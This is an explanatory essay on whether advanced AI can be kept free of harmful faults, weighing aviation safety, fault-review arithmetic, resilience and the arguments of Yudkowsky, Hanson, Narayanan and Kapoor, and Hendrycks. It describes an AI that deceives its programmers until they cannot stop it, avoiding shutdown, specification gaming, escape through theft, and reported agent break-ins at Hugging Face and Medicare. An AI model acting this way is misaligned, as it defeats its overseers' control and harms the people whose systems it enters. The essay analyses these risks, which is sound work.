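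The accidents with aircraft, rockets and medical devices show that careful people can still produce harmful faults, but they don't show that every complex system contains one. Six of Knight and Leveson's 27 missile programs never failed in a million trials, and nobody has found a departure from the specification in seL4's verified code. But these programs are far smaller than the software around a leading AI model, and seL4 still relies on hardware and some unverified code.

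The claim that no method excludes every kind of fault is the most likely to become outdated, since AI has already made it much easier to prove things about code. But in *Security Mindset*, a security specialist with more than 20 years' experience describes spending years looking for ways to make whole classes of vulnerability impossible, and finding practical ones for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. One class, for example, disappeared when web programmers stopped managing memory by hand. This is one person's estimate for one kind of software, but web applications are much simpler than AI systems, and specialists have studied web faults for decades.

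A fault in an AI system can do more harm when the system has authority and is widely used, because every copy shares the fault. Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, worries about AI and robotics because they act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker defeat every system of the same kind. Accidents can spread the same way. A doctor who misremembers a safe dose endangers their own patients, but an AI assistant that made the same mistake would endanger patients in every hospital that used it.

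An advanced AI system might happen to contain no harmful fault, but its developer could not tell it apart from a system with a fault that nothing had yet triggered.

### What does not follow

The argument does not show that disaster is likely, because a chance that nobody has ruled out could be one in ten or one in a trillion. *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software*, an essay written for an AI safety contest, starts from similar premises but suggests that disaster is certain, comparing AI development to stockpiling uranium in the hope that it will assemble itself into a reactor. To support that conclusion, one would also need to show how powerful AI systems will become and that nobody could contain them.

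The argument also does not show that an AI system would seek to do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for this concern separately in a 2016 talk, *AI Alignment*. People travelling to Toronto and to Tokyo both start by going to the airport. Similarly, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of making diamonds would both benefit from more computing power and from not being switched off.

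Yudkowsky acknowledged that such scenarios depend on assumptions about capability. For instance, the system might have to understand that its programmers could change its goals, or be more capable than the people trying to stop it. These assumptions may be true, but they do not follow from the fact that software has faults.

### Would a fault break a system or misdirect it?

Bugs and hardware faults, such as a defective memory chip, usually make a program crash or produce nonsense. A random mistake seems unlikely to give a system a harmful goal and also leave it able to pursue that goal skilfully.

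An AI system's goal and its skills can come from different parts of its training, so a fault can change one and leave the other intact. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues describe competent errors, in which a system skilfully does the wrong thing, such as an assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. A sign error at OpenAI in 2019 led a model to produce fluent text of the kind that the raters had tried to prevent.

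An AI system can cause unintended harm even if its code is correct. *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* describes a hypothetical AI vacuum cleaner that learns to collect as much dirt as possible. In training, this requires the same actions as cleaning the floor, so testing it there cannot show which goal it has learned. In a home with potted plants, the vacuum cleaner knocks them over and collects the soil.

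Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that such a system would be given important work. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that organizations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also expect that an agent trained to maximize a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

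Trials of this kind would catch the vacuum cleaner's fault if someone tested the machine near a plant. They are less likely to catch a fault that appears only when a system has more authority than it had in its trials. The trials can also do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer relied on them. The break-in is strong evidence that faulty training can produce highly effective agents, though it does not show that these agents had a lasting goal of causing harm.

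A system can also do great harm by breaking, without pursuing any goal. The CrowdStrike crash, for example, cost billions of dollars.

### Could AI systems repair their own faults?

If AI models become better than people at finding faults, they might remove their own. Narayanan and Kapoor give some historical support for this hope in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to other programs, have found vulnerabilities for years on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and fuzzers became mainly defensive tools.

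The two researchers acknowledge that earlier changes in computer security were not smooth, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default either, and they think poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk.

Suppose developers add 100 harmful faults with each new version of a system, and an AI reviewer then removes 90% of all the faults present. The first version is released with 10 faults. The second has 110 before the review and 11 after it, and in later versions the number settles at about 11.1. If the reviewer removes 99%, the number settles at about one. Either reviewer would remove most faults before release, but the number would reach zero only if the reviewer missed nothing or the developers stopped adding faults.

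The calculation assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. But a reviewer based on the same model as the system it checks may be unable to detect the same faults as that system, and those faults would remain after the review.

Wrong goals are harder to fix than wrong code, because a reviewer that relies on a wrong specification will treat the harmful behaviour as correct.

Yudkowsky illustrates a further difficulty with a fable about an AI system whose goal is to make people smile. It considers giving them heroin, so its programmers penalize giving people drugs. As the system becomes more capable, it finds that it can avoid the penalty by altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates. By then it also understands that its programmers would change its goal if they knew its plan, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it.

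Yudkowsky did not present this as the most likely outcome. The deception requires a very capable system, but the first part of the story does not. A rule against one bad solution can leave a very similar one available, and a more capable system is more likely to find it.

### What made flying safe

AI developers could perhaps make their systems as safe as airliners, which are complex and depend on software but very rarely crash. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement.

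Aviation achieved this under favourable conditions. Airlines fly a limited number of aircraft types millions of times a year, so even rare faults come to light. Most aircraft carry recorders that survive a crash, and independent investigators publish what they find. Regulators can order changes to every aircraft of a type, as EASA did less than a month after the JetBlue incident. A crash usually destroys only one aircraft, so the industry can learn from it before the same fault destroys another.

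Many of these conditions took decades to create. Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation, steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries in which companies competed at the expense of safety. In their view, such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. They note that regulators have held AI in aviation to existing standards, and they see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where Waymo has done better than less cautious rivals such as Cruise and Uber.

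*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites a saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood", because regulators so often acted only after people had died, and calls for AI regulators to act before a catastrophe. A mature industry can also become less careful. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues attribute the 737 MAX crashes to shortcuts Boeing took to keep up with its competitors.

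Aviation's record is strong evidence that people can make harmful faults very rare, but much weaker evidence that they will do so with AI systems, which change within months, do many different jobs and can fail in many places at once.

### Rate, severity and reversibility

Nobody can rule out harmful faults in advanced AI systems, but the same is true of bridges, lifts and toasters, which people still have good reason to use. The possibility of harmful faults is therefore not enough to justify avoiding a technology. A sensible decision depends on how often faults cause harm, how serious the harm is and whether anyone can undo it.

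This objection is correct, but the argument still counts against any plan that works only if an AI system never fails, such as letting an assistant control every pump in a hospital with no way for nurses to override it.

The fault rate alone can also be misleading. Suppose hospitals use an AI assistant a million times a day, and one use in 100,000 causes harm, which makes ten harmful uses a day. If the assistant later improves but hospitals use it much more, the number of harmful uses could still rise.

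| | Uses per day | Share of uses that cause harm | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Later | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

An imaginary AI assistant at first causes ten incidents a day. Its faults per use then fall tenfold, but its use grows a hundredfold, so it causes a hundred incidents a day. To keep the number at ten, its developers would have had to make each use 100 times safer. Aviation did better because the risk per boarding fell 39-fold while the number of passengers grew by much less than that.

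The assistant's balance of benefit and harm may have improved even though there are more incidents. Each use carries a tenth of the former risk to a patient, and the benefits may have grown a hundredfold. But the staff who treat injured patients have ten times as much work. If the hospitals have also given the assistant more authority, so that each incident injures ten patients instead of one, the number of injured patients has risen a hundredfold.

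People can learn from a failure only if they can recover from it. A hospital can refund a wrong bill and correct the program that produced it. But if a fault could cause a disaster from which nobody recovered, people would need to prevent even one occurrence. A yearly chance of one in 1,000 adds up to about 5% over 50 years. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give the example of a dangerous AI system that escapes its developer's control through a leak or a theft. The developer might never be able to recall it, because anyone with a copy can make more.

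Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk might be zero, and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

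This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of catastrophe, but the lack of an estimate doesn't mean the risk is low. The objection also applies much less to everyday faults, such as wrong settings, because companies can count them.

### One chance or many?

Yudkowsky compares building an AI system smarter than people to launching a space probe. Engineers can design a probe to accept new software from Earth, but they lose the probe if a fault stops it from receiving updates. Rockets also put their parts under stresses that do not occur on the ground. Yudkowsky expects much greater intelligence to strain an AI system's design similarly, so methods that worked on weaker systems may fail.

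Yudkowsky distrusts test results from weaker systems. Testing a system many times helps people estimate how similar systems will behave, but a system that has become smarter can consider actions that it could not think of during testing. Ariane 5 is a real example of this problem, since its software had worked on Ariane 4 but failed when the conditions changed.

*AI safety mindset* notes that security engineers have to defend against intelligent adversaries who look for any flaw. An AI system can expose flaws in a similar way without being hostile. If it searches widely enough for ways to earn a high score, it may find a flaw in the scoring that its designers would never have noticed.

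Quintin Pope rejects this comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing that most fields do not need a security mindset, including child-rearing, which Pope considers an important parallel to training a model. A model may have hostile users later, but it does not face adversaries to the same extent during training. This is probably true of much of training, but OpenAI found that agents in one training run tampered with their surroundings more and more often, which is close to the behaviour security engineers plan for.

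The economist Robin Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about time. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson extrapolates from past economic growth to predict a transition of roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After it, the world economy might double every few months instead of every 15 years. He thinks a decade would be long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems, and that the owners of a profitable AI system would notice if its behaviour changed radically. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that efforts at control work best when people have "actual experience with concrete fielded systems".

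Hanson also described nearly all of today's computer systems as very well tested. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gave two counterexamples. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software used by much of the internet, went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell, a flaw in a program many companies use to record what their software does, for about seven. Both cases count against Hanson's confidence in testing, but they also support the idea that people get more than one chance, because developers fixed both flaws and the internet survived.

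The essay's objection is that past growth rates are a poor guide to something without precedent, and that it is better to reason from how the technology works. Hanson replied in the discussion that critics offered no better way to estimate the speed of change, and that their scenario needed several unlikely assumptions to all be true.

The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. As Hanson would expect, OpenAI's agents failed repeatedly in ways people could study and survive. But the company took 54 days to discover that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare website, so owners do not always notice failures quickly. None of these incidents shows whether people could still correct a system much more capable than themselves.

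### Preventing accidents and surviving them

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that organizations can cause disasters even when nobody is attacking them and competition is weak. Their examples include the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl reactor disasters of 1986, and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory, which killed at least 66 people. They conclude that slowing the race between AI companies would not be enough to prevent accidents.

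AI may be harder to manage than nuclear power in one respect, because engineers understand the physics of a reactor, whereas nobody fully understands how a large AI model works. Even a system that seems excellent can have a serious weakness. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, had a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently once they knew about it.

Following Perrow, the three researchers conclude that AI developers should focus both on preventing accidents and on keeping those that do happen from becoming catastrophes. They recommend several independent layers of protection, a senior executive responsible for risk, and internal auditors who report directly to the board. They also want companies to provide evidence that their plans are safe before training begins, instead of waiting for critics to find a danger.

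These proposals come mostly from other industries, so the evidence that they would work for AI is indirect. The three researchers cite disasters and organizations that have avoided them, such as those that run aircraft carriers and air traffic control, but these examples do not show how much any one practice reduces the risk. The case for limiting the damage from accidents is less uncertain, because doing so helps however often accidents occur.

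Narayanan and Kapoor also want to limit the damage, but they put more of the protection outside the AI system. Their approach, which they call resilience, is to act before harm occurs so that society can withstand it and recover. They propose early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences for essential services. They think these measures would be worthwhile however capable AI turns out to be.

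They recommend that organizations use established engineering methods. The imaginary hospital, for instance, could let its AI assistant control the pumps on only one ward, make the assistant's changes easy to reverse, and add a circuit breaker that stops the assistant automatically if doses pass a set limit. These measures would help whether the cause was a bug, a wrong setting, a specification gap or an intruder, so the hospital would not have to predict which.

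The two sides disagree more about who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and wide access, including models that anyone can download, because they fear that concentrating AI in a few hands would create single points of failure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside say that developers should not release the most powerful systems openly. Both policies have drawbacks when models are faulty. A single flaw is less likely to affect all hospitals if they use many different models than if they rely on a few. But a developer can't make everyone who has downloaded a faulty model replace it, whereas it can correct a model that it runs on its own servers.

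Narayanan and Kapoor accept that wide access might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. They also acknowledge limits to their optimism about accidents. For example, an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. In their 2026 essay, they add that the US government has done little to build resilience, partly because building it requires many agencies and organizations to work together.

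*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects which are gradual at first may later speed up, leaving hospitals and governments less time to learn from one failure before the next. Resilience also requires that enough people, institutions and equipment survive to carry out the recovery, so it protects better against frequent, limited failures than against a single failure that destroys the means of recovery.
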